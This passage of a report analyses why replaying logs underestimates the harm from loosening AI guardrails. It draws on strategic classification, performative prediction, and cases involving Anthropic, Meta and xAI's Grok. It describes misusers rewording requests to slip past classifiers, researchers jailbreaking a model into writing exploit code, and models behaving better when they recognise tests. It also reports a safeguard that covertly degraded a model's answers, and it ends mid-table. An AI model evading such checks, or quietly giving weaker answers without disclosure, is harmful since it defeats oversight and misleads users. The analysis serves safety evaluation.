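| Share of band released | Harmful requests sent | Average harms caused | Average forecast for the band |
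|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 3 | 150 |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 250 |
| 25% | 450 | 113 | 450 |
| 100% | 450 | 450 | 450 |

In this version, the forecast is right only if the developer releases more than 20% of the band, which would cause more than 90 harms a month.

In practice, misusers respond to the chance of success they believe they have. If everyone knew exactly where the boundary was, nobody would send the 150 harmful requests that the old rule is certain to block, so the people who send them presumably expect to get through. Similarly, newcomers arrive only once they hear that the rule has changed.

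Word of mouth could treble the harm by itself. Suppose every three successful misuses lead to two more attempts. Under the new rule these attempts also succeed, so the first 150 lead to 100 more, which lead to about 67 more, and so on:

150 / (1 − 2/3) = 450

With a 2% release, most follow-up attempts fail, so the chain ends almost at once and the average forecast rises only from 150 to 152. If each success led to one or more further attempts, the total under the new rule would keep growing until something else limited it.

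### How people reshape their requests

Spam filters had this problem long before AI guardrails. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) describe how simple filters worked well until spammers learned to alter their messages. They model filtering as a game in which the spammer finds the least burdensome change that would get a message through, and makes it only if the benefit of getting through outweighs the burden. Part of the burden is that an altered message may no longer sell the product. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for tracking gradual changes in data don't solve this, because those methods don't let the changes depend on the classifier.

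Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give a more general version. An institution publishes a classifier *f* that returns 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A person whose true characteristics are *x* then presents the characteristics *y* that maximize:

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Here *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* to *y*. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person changes something only if some change that would get them accepted costs less than 2. For example, if a school favored applicants from homes with many books, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

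Suppose getting a request past the guardrail is worth 20 to a misuser, and each 0.1 reduction in the request's score takes away 5 of that value, because rewording takes effort and makes the answer less useful. The misuser would then accept any reduction of less than 0.4. Under the old threshold of 0.5, that is enough to get any request scoring below 0.9 through. Under the new threshold of 0.7, it is enough to get every request through, since even a score of 1 has to fall by only slightly more than 0.3.

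Harmful requests that used to score 0.7 or more can therefore reappear in the newly allowed band, although a replay counts them as blocked under both rules. Requests can also move up into the band, because someone who toned down a request from 0.65 to 0.49 to satisfy the old rule can now send the original version. The toned-down request is among the 960,000 allowed ones in the log, so a replay counts it as unchanged.

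Keeping the threshold secret gives limited protection. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often work it out from the classifier's decisions. Hiding the decisions too would make this harder but would mislead honest users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic launched the model with a safeguard that secretly weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected strongly, and within about a day the company said it would make the safeguard visible. A visible safeguard lets users know when they are getting less help, but it gives the same information to anyone looking for the boundary.

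### Harm depends on the population a rule creates

Economists have long worried about this kind of feedback. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it was meant to predict. The best-known version is the Lucas critique of 1976, in which Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. For example, a bank with armed guards may never have been robbed, but that doesn't show it could safely dismiss the guards.

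Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning a formula for the problem. Let *θ* be a rule and *D*(*θ*) the distribution of requests and outcomes that results from putting it into force. If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the loss in case *z*, the performative risk of the rule is:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The rule appears twice because it affects both what happens in each case and which cases arise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title, separate the two effects. If *φ* is the old rule:

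PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

The first term is the harm the new rule would cause if people kept behaving as they did under the old one. A perfect replay, with every missing outcome filled in, would measure only this term. The part in brackets is the change in harm caused by people adapting to the new rule. In the example, the monthly totals are 246 + (546 − 246) = 546.

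A developer could put an upper bound on the second part by assuming that a small change in the rule changes the population only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues call *D* *ε*-sensitive if the distance between the populations under any two rules is at most *ε* times the distance between the rules. But misuse may not change so gradually. In the simplest version of the attempt model, nobody tries as the chance of success rises from 0 to 5%, and then everyone tries at once. Differences between people would make the increase more gradual, but a widely shared success could make it sudden again.

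Many companies retrain their classifier every so often to handle changes in their data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable rule if the population doesn't react too strongly to the rule and the loss function meets certain conditions. A rule is stable if no other rule would do better on the data collected under it, but another rule might still cause less harm once the population had responded to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data collected under them never give a reason to change them.

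*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) drops the assumption that the population responds smoothly, and offers a way to reach stability with few deployments when the loss function is convex. But each deployment of a guardrail exposes the public to a rule whose harm the developer doesn't yet know.

### Can a developer estimate the response in advance?

A developer can't use the old rule's log to estimate how misusers will respond to a looser rule without making assumptions about that response. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that reliable learning from the original data is impossible if there are no limits on how a classifier can change the population.

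Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe how a developer with more data could deploy several rules, record the population that each one produces, and fit a model of the response. The model can be wrong because there were too few observations (statistical error) or because it has the wrong form (misspecification error).

Suppose the developer releases 1%, 2% and then 4% of the band, each for long enough to remove nearly all random variation. In the simplest attempt model, each release gives a forecast of 150, because nobody new arrives until the chance of success exceeds 5%. A straight line through these points also predicts 150 for a full release, but the true figure is 450. The statistical error is close to zero and the misspecification error is 300.

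The survey covers models that roughly match the three responses. In one, a new rule changes the proportions of different groups of users, which could represent new arrivals. Another, strategic classification, describes how people reshape their requests. In a third, rejected applicants copy some characteristics of randomly chosen people. This model fits the spread of misuse poorly, because a misuser would copy someone who had succeeded.

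Little real data exists to test such models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a population responded to a series of deployed models. Most experiments take a fixed dataset and add an invented reaction, so they show how a method performs if people behave as the researchers assumed.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) uses a large field experiment in Kenya to model how hard it is for people to manipulate the different behaviors an algorithm takes into account. Decision rules that allowed for this difficulty performed better than standard ones. A guardrail developer could similarly give more weight to signals that are hard to fake. Knowing how hard each signal is to fake would help predict how people reshape requests, but not how many newcomers a looser rule would attract.

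Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe ways to plan for the worst case within a range of plausible responses. In the example, the developer might assume that harmful requests in the band could stay at 150 or grow up to fivefold, which would put total harm between 246 and 846. The factor of five is a judgment, but the wide range shows how much the decision depends on adaptation.

Timing is another difficulty. Drivers may respond to a navigation app within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn what a lender looks for. A model in the survey assumes that a fixed share of the population adjusts in each period. If a fifth of the remaining adjustment happens each month, the harm in the band after *t* months is:

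450 − 300 × 0.8^*t*

This gives 210 harms in the first month, 296 in the third and 429 in the twelfth. Even with the new rule fully in force, the first month's count would be less than half the eventual monthly count.

### What happened after real rule changes

Pandemic relief in the United States shows how quickly misuse can grow when checks are weak. The Paycheck Protection Program provided $793 billion in forgivable loans to small businesses. Finance researchers Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, quoted in CFO Dive, wrote that it "did not include robust verification requirements". They looked for warning signs such as misreported income. According to American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*, about 10% of loans from financial technology companies had such signs early in the program, rising to more than 40% by the end of its third round.

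In a later paper, *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024) tested whether fraud spread through social connections. They compared zip codes that had the same rate of suspicious loans in the first round but different Facebook ties to areas with a lot of suspected fraud. The rate then grew much faster where those ties were strong. Physical distance made no difference once the researchers accounted for social ties, and the results were extremely similar when they used only ties to distant places, such as those over 500 miles away.

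The researchers also identified 136 public social media groups about pandemic relief and matched more than 17,600 members to loan records. Rates of suspicious loans were substantially higher among members of groups that appeared, from their language, to promote fraud. Group members tended to use the online lender that their group discussed most, which suggests that they shared practical advice.

This is evidence for sharing, but a warning sign isn't proof of fraud, and connected places may be alike in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The program was also new, so there was no earlier period with stricter checks to compare it with. Changes in who applied, or in how lenders screened applicants, could explain part of the rise from 10% to 40%.

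Other kinds of misuse have spread more slowly. Griffin and colleagues cite research showing that misreporting income to get more from a US tax credit grew from about 1% in 1996 to about 3% in 2009. It tripled, as in the invented example, but over 13 years. They also cite evidence that stricter paperwork for relief loans above $150,000 reduced fraud in 2021, as the attempt model would predict when an attempt takes more effort.

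In social media moderation, the closest case is Meta's decision in January 2025 to remove less content from Facebook and Instagram. The company raised the thresholds of some automated systems and switched others off. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), its mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Most kinds of rule-breaking content remained about as common as before, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes this both to people sharing more of it and to its own efforts to reduce mistakes, so the increase combines adaptation with the direct effect of weaker enforcement.

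Later figures are even harder to interpret. Violent and graphic content on Facebook reached 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the change. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest increase to world events, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) largely attributes an earlier increase to changes in how reviewers label samples. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that these figures also miss content that Meta's relaxed rules now permit. Without a comparison group that kept the old rule, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from adaptation.

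The Nextdoor trials did have comparison groups. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports that even a filter that reduced views of offensive posts by 95% didn't significantly change how much offensive content people wrote. But the trials assigned filters to viewers, so they tested whether people who see less offensive content write less of it, not how people react when a rule stops their own posts.

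The Nextdoor paper also describes a Facebook study that deals more directly with people who write comments. They became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one and notified them, but the study found no significant effect when Facebook hid comments without notice. Users see a chatbot's refusals too, so they are likely to respond when the refusals stop.

How far these results apply elsewhere is uncertain. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) note that studies of moderation often cover only one or a few interventions because researchers lack comprehensive data. They assembled a larger dataset to allow comparisons.

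### Would determined misusers get through anyway?

Developers who want to loosen a guardrail may reply that determined misusers already get past it or use another system. If so, the old rule mainly inconveniences everyone else, and misusers should change their behavior little under the new one.

The first part of this reply is true of some people. If they already get through, their harm is among the 96 recorded outcomes, and the looser rule doesn't add it again. But the newcomers in the attempt model are less determined people, who didn't find an attempt worth the trouble under the old rule.

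A looser rule also saves determined misusers effort. Suppose a misuser succeeds once in every 50 attempts on average. If every attempt succeeds under the new rule, the same effort produces 50 successes. Anthropic used a similar argument to defend its limits on help with AI development. Goldman reports that the company said enforcing them through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms."

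Whether people go elsewhere depends on how good the alternatives are. Chip cards made it harder to use counterfeit cards in shops, and in many countries online card fraud rose significantly soon afterward. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, finds no such surge in the United States, where the change began in 2015. On the largest debit card networks, online fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 spent in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the change could have had much effect. It then rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years.

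Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move because they could still exploit the magnetic stripe on cards, and because online merchants and banks already had fairly advanced defenses. An earlier Kansas City Fed briefing (2025) supports the first explanation. Counterfeit fraud hadn't declined on the largest networks, although on another group of networks it fell from 4.4 cents per $100 in 2017 to 1.7 cents in 2021.

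Some people who lose access don't look for a replacement. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) studied a Reddit forum for people leaving the "red pill" movement, an online subculture hostile to feminism. Activity on the forum rose after platforms moderated fringe communities, so some affected users may have been leaving the movement instead of rebuilding it elsewhere.

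Displacement matters when a developer wants to know how much harm a looser rule adds to the world. If two-thirds of the 450 harms in the band would otherwise have happened with another system's help, the new rule adds only 150. The developer therefore has a good reason to compare a model with its competitors before deciding how strictly to guard it. But the developer's own system would still be involved in 546 harmful outcomes a month, so the exploration forecast of 246 would still be wrong.

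### What expert adversarial testing can measure

Before loosening a guardrail, a developer can ask experts to try to misuse the system. This shows whether misuse is possible and roughly how much skill and effort it takes, and gives some information about the chance of success. It doesn't show how often misuse will occur, because in the attempt model that also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how much a success is worth to them, and testing reveals little about either.

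Suppose experts testing the model get dangerous help in 5 of 100 attempts under the old rule and in 60 of 100 under the new one. If an attempt costs $1, it used to be worthwhile only for someone who valued success at more than $20. Now a value above about $1.67 is enough. The developer learns that the looser rule would tempt people with much less motivation, which a log can't show. But the test doesn't show how many people would try. If 50 people with the experts' skills each tried once under the new rule, about 30 would succeed, and if 5,000 did, about 3,000 would.

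Testers are also usually more skilled than ordinary misusers, so their success rate may overstate the average misuser's, at least until someone publishes a technique that anyone can copy. Like replays, their tests measure how often the AI gives dangerous answers, not how much harm those answers cause.

If experts try to misuse the AI under the looser rule and fail, that is weaker evidence of safety than a success would be of danger. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still 3%, by the rule of three, and that limit applies only to attempts like the experts'. Members of the public may have more time and try things the experts didn't.

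Knowing that misuse is possible may be enough to decide when a single success could be catastrophic. But when a developer has to weigh 30,000 more answered requests against additional fraud, the decision depends on how many people will try to commit it, which expert testing can't measure.

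## Does replay always err on the low side, and what do real cases show?

Replay can underestimate or overestimate the harm from a looser guardrail. It underestimates harm when the newly allowed requests are more dangerous than the developer assumes, or when the looser rule attracts new misuse. It can overestimate harm when those requests are mostly harmless, or when the developer counts retries, mislabeled answers or help that people could easily get elsewhere. Guardrail changes at Anthropic, Meta and xAI give some evidence of both errors, but the published figures don't include a comparison with similar users who stayed under the old rule.

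### What decides the direction of the error

The harm that a looser rule adds is:

added harm = (*N* − *d*) × *r* + *A*

Here *N* is the number of requests in the band, *d* is the number of retries that people wouldn't send if their first attempt succeeded, *r* is the harm rate among the rest, and *A* is the extra harm from adaptation. If we ignore retries, the invented example gives 30,000 × (1 / 200) + 300 = 450, compared with the naive forecast of 3.

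The forecast of 3 would be too high only if the band were safer than the average allowed request and the looser rule attracted almost no new misuse. That is unlikely if the classifier's score tracks risk. Importance weighting without overlap predicts no added harm, so its forecast can't be too high.

More elaborate replays can overestimate harm more easily because they start from larger numbers. Suppose a developer generates the missing answers and finds 3,000 dangerous ones in the band. If the developer counts each one as a harm, the forecast is 3,000, when the true figure is 150 before adaptation and 450 after.

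### How a replay can overestimate harm

Kireyev found that people often rephrase a refused request, so a log can contain several versions of it. Suppose the 150 harmful requests in the band come from only 50 people, who each send three versions and commit one fraud if any version gets through. The looser rule would lead to 50 frauds. If the developer releases a random 2% of requests, about 3 frauds follow on average, and counting each of them 50 times gives a forecast of about 147. Choosing 2% of users at random instead would give the right average. Retries affect the naive replay less. If 6,000 of the 30,000 requests are retries, leaving them out lowers its forecast only from 3 to 2.4.

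Automated graders can also inflate the count. Suppose a grader correctly flags all 3,000 dangerous answers in the band but also flags 10% of the 27,000 harmless ones. The developer then counts 5,700 dangerous answers, almost twice the true number. These false flags may be especially common in the band, because the wording that led the guardrail to block a harmless request can mislead the grader too. They don't cancel out as they can when a developer compares two models, because the old rule refused these requests and so produced no harmless answers to flag by mistake.

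A band can also be safer than its scores suggest. A classifier may measure how closely a request resembles a forbidden topic rather than the chance that someone will do harm. If the band consisted of questions about lab results and school biology, its harm rate might be 1 in 100,000. The looser rule would then add 0.3 harmful outcomes a month, so the naive forecast of 3 would be ten times too high and the more careful forecast of 30 a hundred times too high. But the developer could hardly confirm this from outcomes. Even if it released all 30,000 requests and saw no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 1 in 10,000, the same as the average for allowed traffic.

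Finally, a dangerous answer may add little risk if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls on the model. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. A grader could reasonably have labeled Fable 5's answers dangerous, but an attacker would have gained little from them. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, although researchers from a US government center also tested the safeguards and judged them very strong. The company has since proposed rating ways around a guardrail partly by "capability gain", meaning how much more they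 let a user do than existing tools already allow.

The same reasoning applies when a guardrail reroutes requests to a weaker model. Suppose the weaker model's answers to the 30,000 requests in the band lead to 40 harmful outcomes a month, and the stronger model's answers would lead to 150. Loosening the rule would then add 110 a month. The log of rerouted requests also records some of what people do with an answer, which a log of refusals does not.

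### Anthropic's biology safeguards

Anthropic's change to Fable 5 in August 2026 is a real case involving a band of requests that the developer believed to be mostly harmless. Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use (useful for either medicine or weapons) and clearly harmful. The classifier is meant to block the last two groups. It also blocks "very likely benign" requests as a precaution, and these blocked requests make up the safety margin.

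At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In the meantime, biology questions went to the less capable Claude Opus 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the overblocking became a running joke and some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

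Anthropic retrained the classifier on rules that describe harmless uses in detail, rather than only raising its threshold. If the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, it can allow many more harmless requests without allowing many more dual-use ones. Fable 5 now answers more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, and gives health professionals more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic plans to offer professional researchers access by other routes.

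In its testing, Anthropic measured an 85% fall in fallbacks, which are requests rerouted to the weaker model. Re-scoring a log can produce a number like that. The announcement doesn't say how often the newly allowed requests lead to harm, and no later figure appears to be public.

It also says only that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, not how many it misses. Suppose the old classifier caught 99% of dangerous requests and the new one catches 95%. Five times as many would get through, and fallbacks could still fall by 85%, because dangerous requests are a small part of the total.

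A safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a guardrail. According to Anthropic, someone with a minor jailbreak may get an answer to a request inside the margin without reaching anything harmful. With a narrower margin, the same jailbreak could get closer to dangerous material, unless retraining has also made the classifier harder to fool. A replay of ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal this risk, because most people asking about their lab results aren't trying to trick the classifier.

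A replay of this change could therefore err in both directions. It could overestimate the harm from ordinary health questions, which are probably safer than the average request, and miss a very rare attacker who disguises a dangerous request as one of them. The second error matters much more when the potential harm is catastrophic. Watching what happens after the update wouldn't settle the question soon either, because a year without a biological attack involving Fable 5 is likely under both the old rule and the new one.

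### Meta's looser moderation

Meta's change in January 2025 affected far more common kinds of harm, and the company has published figures on them since then. Meta stopped proactively looking for many less severe violations on Facebook and Instagram and began to rely more on user reports. It had estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

Meta's main measure of harm is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that involve rule-breaking material. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025), its first report after the announcement, that it had seen no meaningful effect on prevalence so far. The report came out in late February, less than two months after the change.

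The figures for the first full quarter were still reassuring. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose by somewhat more, and most other categories stayed about the same. But violent content on Facebook then kept rising:

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
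|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the loosening) |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Second of 2025 | increased | changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automated detection |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | world events |

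Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the best evidence that loosening the rules increased harm. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company attributes the increase to its own effort to reduce mistakes and says it took further steps to limit the effect. Meta can see which systems it changed and what those systems caught before, and it had no reason to blame its own policy without good evidence. Meta also reports that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began, so the benefit was large too.

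The later figures are harder to interpret because Meta also changed how it measures prevalence. Reviewers label a sample of content, and the result depends on how they apply the rules. Even before the loosening, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. In early 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the next figures would also reflect the use of AI in measurement. The rise since 2024 therefore combines the effects of looser enforcement, new labeling methods and real events.

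Other categories changed little or improved. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta began using language models to find content its other systems had missed. Because Meta was tightening enforcement in some areas by 2026, the figures no longer reflect the effect of loosening alone. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that the AI systems that have replaced many human moderators often remove posts that break no rule. Meta disputes this and says the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people in its latest tests.

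### When the definition of harm changes too

Hate speech is the most confusing category because Meta loosened the rules as well as their enforcement. Ortutay (2025) reported the change at the time in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*. A post that broke the rules in December but is allowed under the new rules in February disappears from the count of violations, even though people still see it.

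Suppose 20 in every 100,000 views were of content that broke the old rules before the change. Afterward, 30 in every 100,000 are of content that would have broken the old rules, but the new rules permit 12 of those. The company would report a fall from 20 to 18, even though views of content that broke the old rules had risen by half.

The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports evidence given in July 2026 to a royal commission on antisemitism. Facebook removed 5.8 million items as hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. When asked for a plausible explanation for the drop, a Meta policy director said he didn't know.

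Fewer mistakes can probably explain only part of this drop. If 20% of the 5.8 million removals were mistakes, which is the top of the range Meta gave for removals of all kinds, eliminating every mistake would account for about 1.2 million of the 4.6 million fewer removals. The rest must come from posts that the new rules permit, violations that nobody reported, or a fall in the number of hateful posts. Yet The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesman as saying that the prevalence of hateful conduct didn't increase during 2025. By Meta's measure, a prediction of prevalence based on the expected drop in removals would have been much too high. One possible reason is that prevalence counts views, so leaving up a post that almost nobody sees hardly changes it. Another is that the definition of hateful conduct changed.

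The simplest remedy is to judge both periods by the same rules. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this with nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook pages of 100 members of the US House of Representatives. The group used an AI classifier to look for comments from the six months before the change and the six months after it that probably broke Meta's current rules. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000.

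A fixed definition rules out one explanation for the increase but leaves several others. Donald Trump returned to office in the same month, and political arguments may have become more heated or drawn more comments. If the total number of comments had doubled, the rate of threats per comment would have roughly doubled instead of quadrupling. Researchers who scrape a page also miss the comments Meta has already removed. If people had written 7,600 threats in each period and Meta had removed 5,800 of the earlier ones, the researchers would have found the same increase because more threats stayed online.

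These results can be consistent with Meta's claim that hateful conduct didn't become more common overall. Suppose 1% of all views of hateful content occur on politicians' pages. If those views quadrupled and everything else stayed the same, the total would rise by only 3%, too little to notice in Meta's rounded figures. A guardrail's developer would have the same trouble detecting harm from overall figures if a looser rule mainly hurt a small group, such as elderly victims of fraud.

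A control group would have helped with most of these questions. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports that in the first Nextdoor trial, people whose comments section filtered out some offensive comments visited the site 8% more often in the 30 days after joining the trial than in the 30 days before. Visits also rose by about 9% among people who saw every comment. Without that second group, someone might have credited the filter with the increase. Visits rose in both groups partly because people joined the trial by visiting the site, so everyone was active on the first day. If Meta had kept the old enforcement for a random group of users, world events and new labeling methods would have affected both groups alike. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because people in the two groups would have seen some of each other's posts.

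### Grok's image editing

xAI's chatbot, Grok, showed how fast demand can grow once people see that a system has few limits. Grok has a public account on X, where anyone can ask it to alter a photo and see what it produced for others. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports a surge of complaints after an "edit image" button appeared in late December 2025. Users were asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos.

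On December 31, Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted on X. Grok posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

Estimates of how many images were sexualized depend on the definition and the grader. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children, used a random sample of 20,000, and estimated 65%, or just over 3 million. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* examined another 20,000 images, from December 25 to January 1, and found people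 in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

The previous nine days produced 311,762 images. Even if all of them had been sexualized, a forecast that assumed the same volume would have predicted only 311,762 more sexualized images. The lowest estimate of the actual number is 1.8 million, nearly six times as many. Better grading of the earlier images couldn't have closed that gap, because most of the later requests hadn't been made yet.

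This wasn't a clean test of loosening a guardrail, because xAI had added a new feature, its owner had publicized it to a huge audience, and users could see each other's results. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed, or how many people were just trying out a novelty. But ordinary variation in traffic is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold rise in nine days, and the number of images fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users on January 8. X later told users that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then left most requests for bikinis unanswered but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

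The case is also relevant to the argument that a looser rule adds little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. Tools for making such images already existed, and people who lose one source may look for another. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines what happened when the United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. The researchers compared a forum's section for "adult requests" with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison series that stands in for a missing control group. The section received more posts than the synthetic control, and 86% of the posts the researchers sampled asked for AI-made sexual images of real people. The evidence is weak, because the section's gap ranked first among only ten series, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

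But easier access can greatly increase use even when alternatives exist. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least 40 times that many sexualized images in nine days, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because a video takes more work than an image. A developer who assumes that misusers will get the same help elsewhere needs to ask how many of them would take the trouble.

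## When must a staged rollout replace simulation?

Neither Meta nor xAI published a comparison with similar users who stayed under the old rule. A staged rollout provides one because it applies the new rule to a growing share of users, under stopping conditions the developer sets in advance. It has to replace simulation when a looser guardrail is likely to change what people ask for, since recorded requests can't reflect that change. But a rollout lets some harm happen, so it is acceptable only if the developer can trace the harm and reverse the change in time. When a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer can't justify a rollout either.

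### Five questions

The choice of method depends on how severe one failure in the newly allowed band would be, whether the developer can undo the change, and whether and how soon it can observe the harm. It also depends on whether the old rule leaves overlap in that band and whether users are likely to adapt.

| One failure | Harm traceable in time? | Overlap? | Adaptation likely? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
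| Catastrophic, or impossible to undo | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes or no | No live test on the public |
| Moderate and mostly reversible | No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Improve tracing before any live test |
| Moderate and mostly reversible | Yes | Yes | No | Replay with importance weighting |
| Moderate and mostly reversible | Yes | No | No | Exploration |
| Moderate and mostly reversible | Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Staged rollout |

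Severity and reversibility come first because they can rule out every method that lets blocked requests through. A developer can reset a threshold in minutes, but people keep the answers they have already received. If someone publishes working code for breaking into a common program, resetting the threshold doesn't withdraw the code. The developer must therefore consider how much damage would remain after restoring the old threshold.

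A live test must last at least as long as harm takes to come to light. If a typical fraud is discovered after two months, each stage of a rollout must last at least two months. If discovery takes two years, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the first result arrives. Faster signals, such as a rise in dangerous answers or complaints, can be a good reason to stop early, but their absence is a poor reason to expand the rollout because such signals don't show what people did with the answers.

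Replay is enough when the old rule leaves overlap and people are unlikely to react. It is also enough for many questions about the model's own behavior. A model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test, but replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of those from some conventional tests. OpenAI also reports that an automated search through replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

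OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for dangers too rare for replay to measure. Loosening a guardrail can also change what people ask for so abruptly that past traffic is a poor guide.

How users will adapt to a looser guardrail is the hardest thing to judge in advance. They are more likely to adapt when misuse is profitable, attempts take little effort and people can easily share what worked. Allowing help with fake invoices may attract many criminals, while allowing questions about cholesterol results will probably attract few.

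A single band can contain both kinds of request. If the developer evaluates them together, the safe requests make the average look good, and the dangerous ones are allowed too. The developer should therefore divide the band and answer the five questions for each part. Anthropic in effect did this when it let Fable 5 answer everyday health questions but kept blocking virology.

### Running a rollout

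The developer in the invented example would need a staged rollout if it decided that fraud is moderately severe, that investigators can trace it within 60 days, and that the looser rule may attract new misuse.

The developer first writes down which outcomes count as harm and how investigators will look for them. This prevents the definition from changing halfway through, as happened with Meta's hate speech figures, making them hard to interpret. Investigators should search equally hard in every group and, if possible, not know which rule applied to each user. If they examine users of the looser rule more closely, they will find more fraud among them even if it is no more common.

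Next, the developer randomly assigns 5% of users to the new rule for a month. As in a random release, assignment is by user, not by request, and each user keeps the same rule throughout the stage.

Users outside the 5% rollout stay under the old rule and form the comparison group. In a normal month, 5% of users account for about 4.8 of the 96 harms in traffic that the old rule allows. If a data leak at a bank doubles fraud everywhere, it doubles in both groups. The comparison also shows when harm has only moved into the band. If someone no longer has to tone a request down but commits the same fraud they would have committed under the old rule, that fraud would be counted as new harm in a tally of the band alone.

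During the month, 1,500 requests from the band pass. The developer decides in advance to stop if three of them lead to harm. If requests lead to harm independently of one another, the chance of stopping depends on the true rate as follows:

| True harm rate in the band | Added harms per month at full release | Average harms in the 5% stage | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 150 | 7.5 | 98% |
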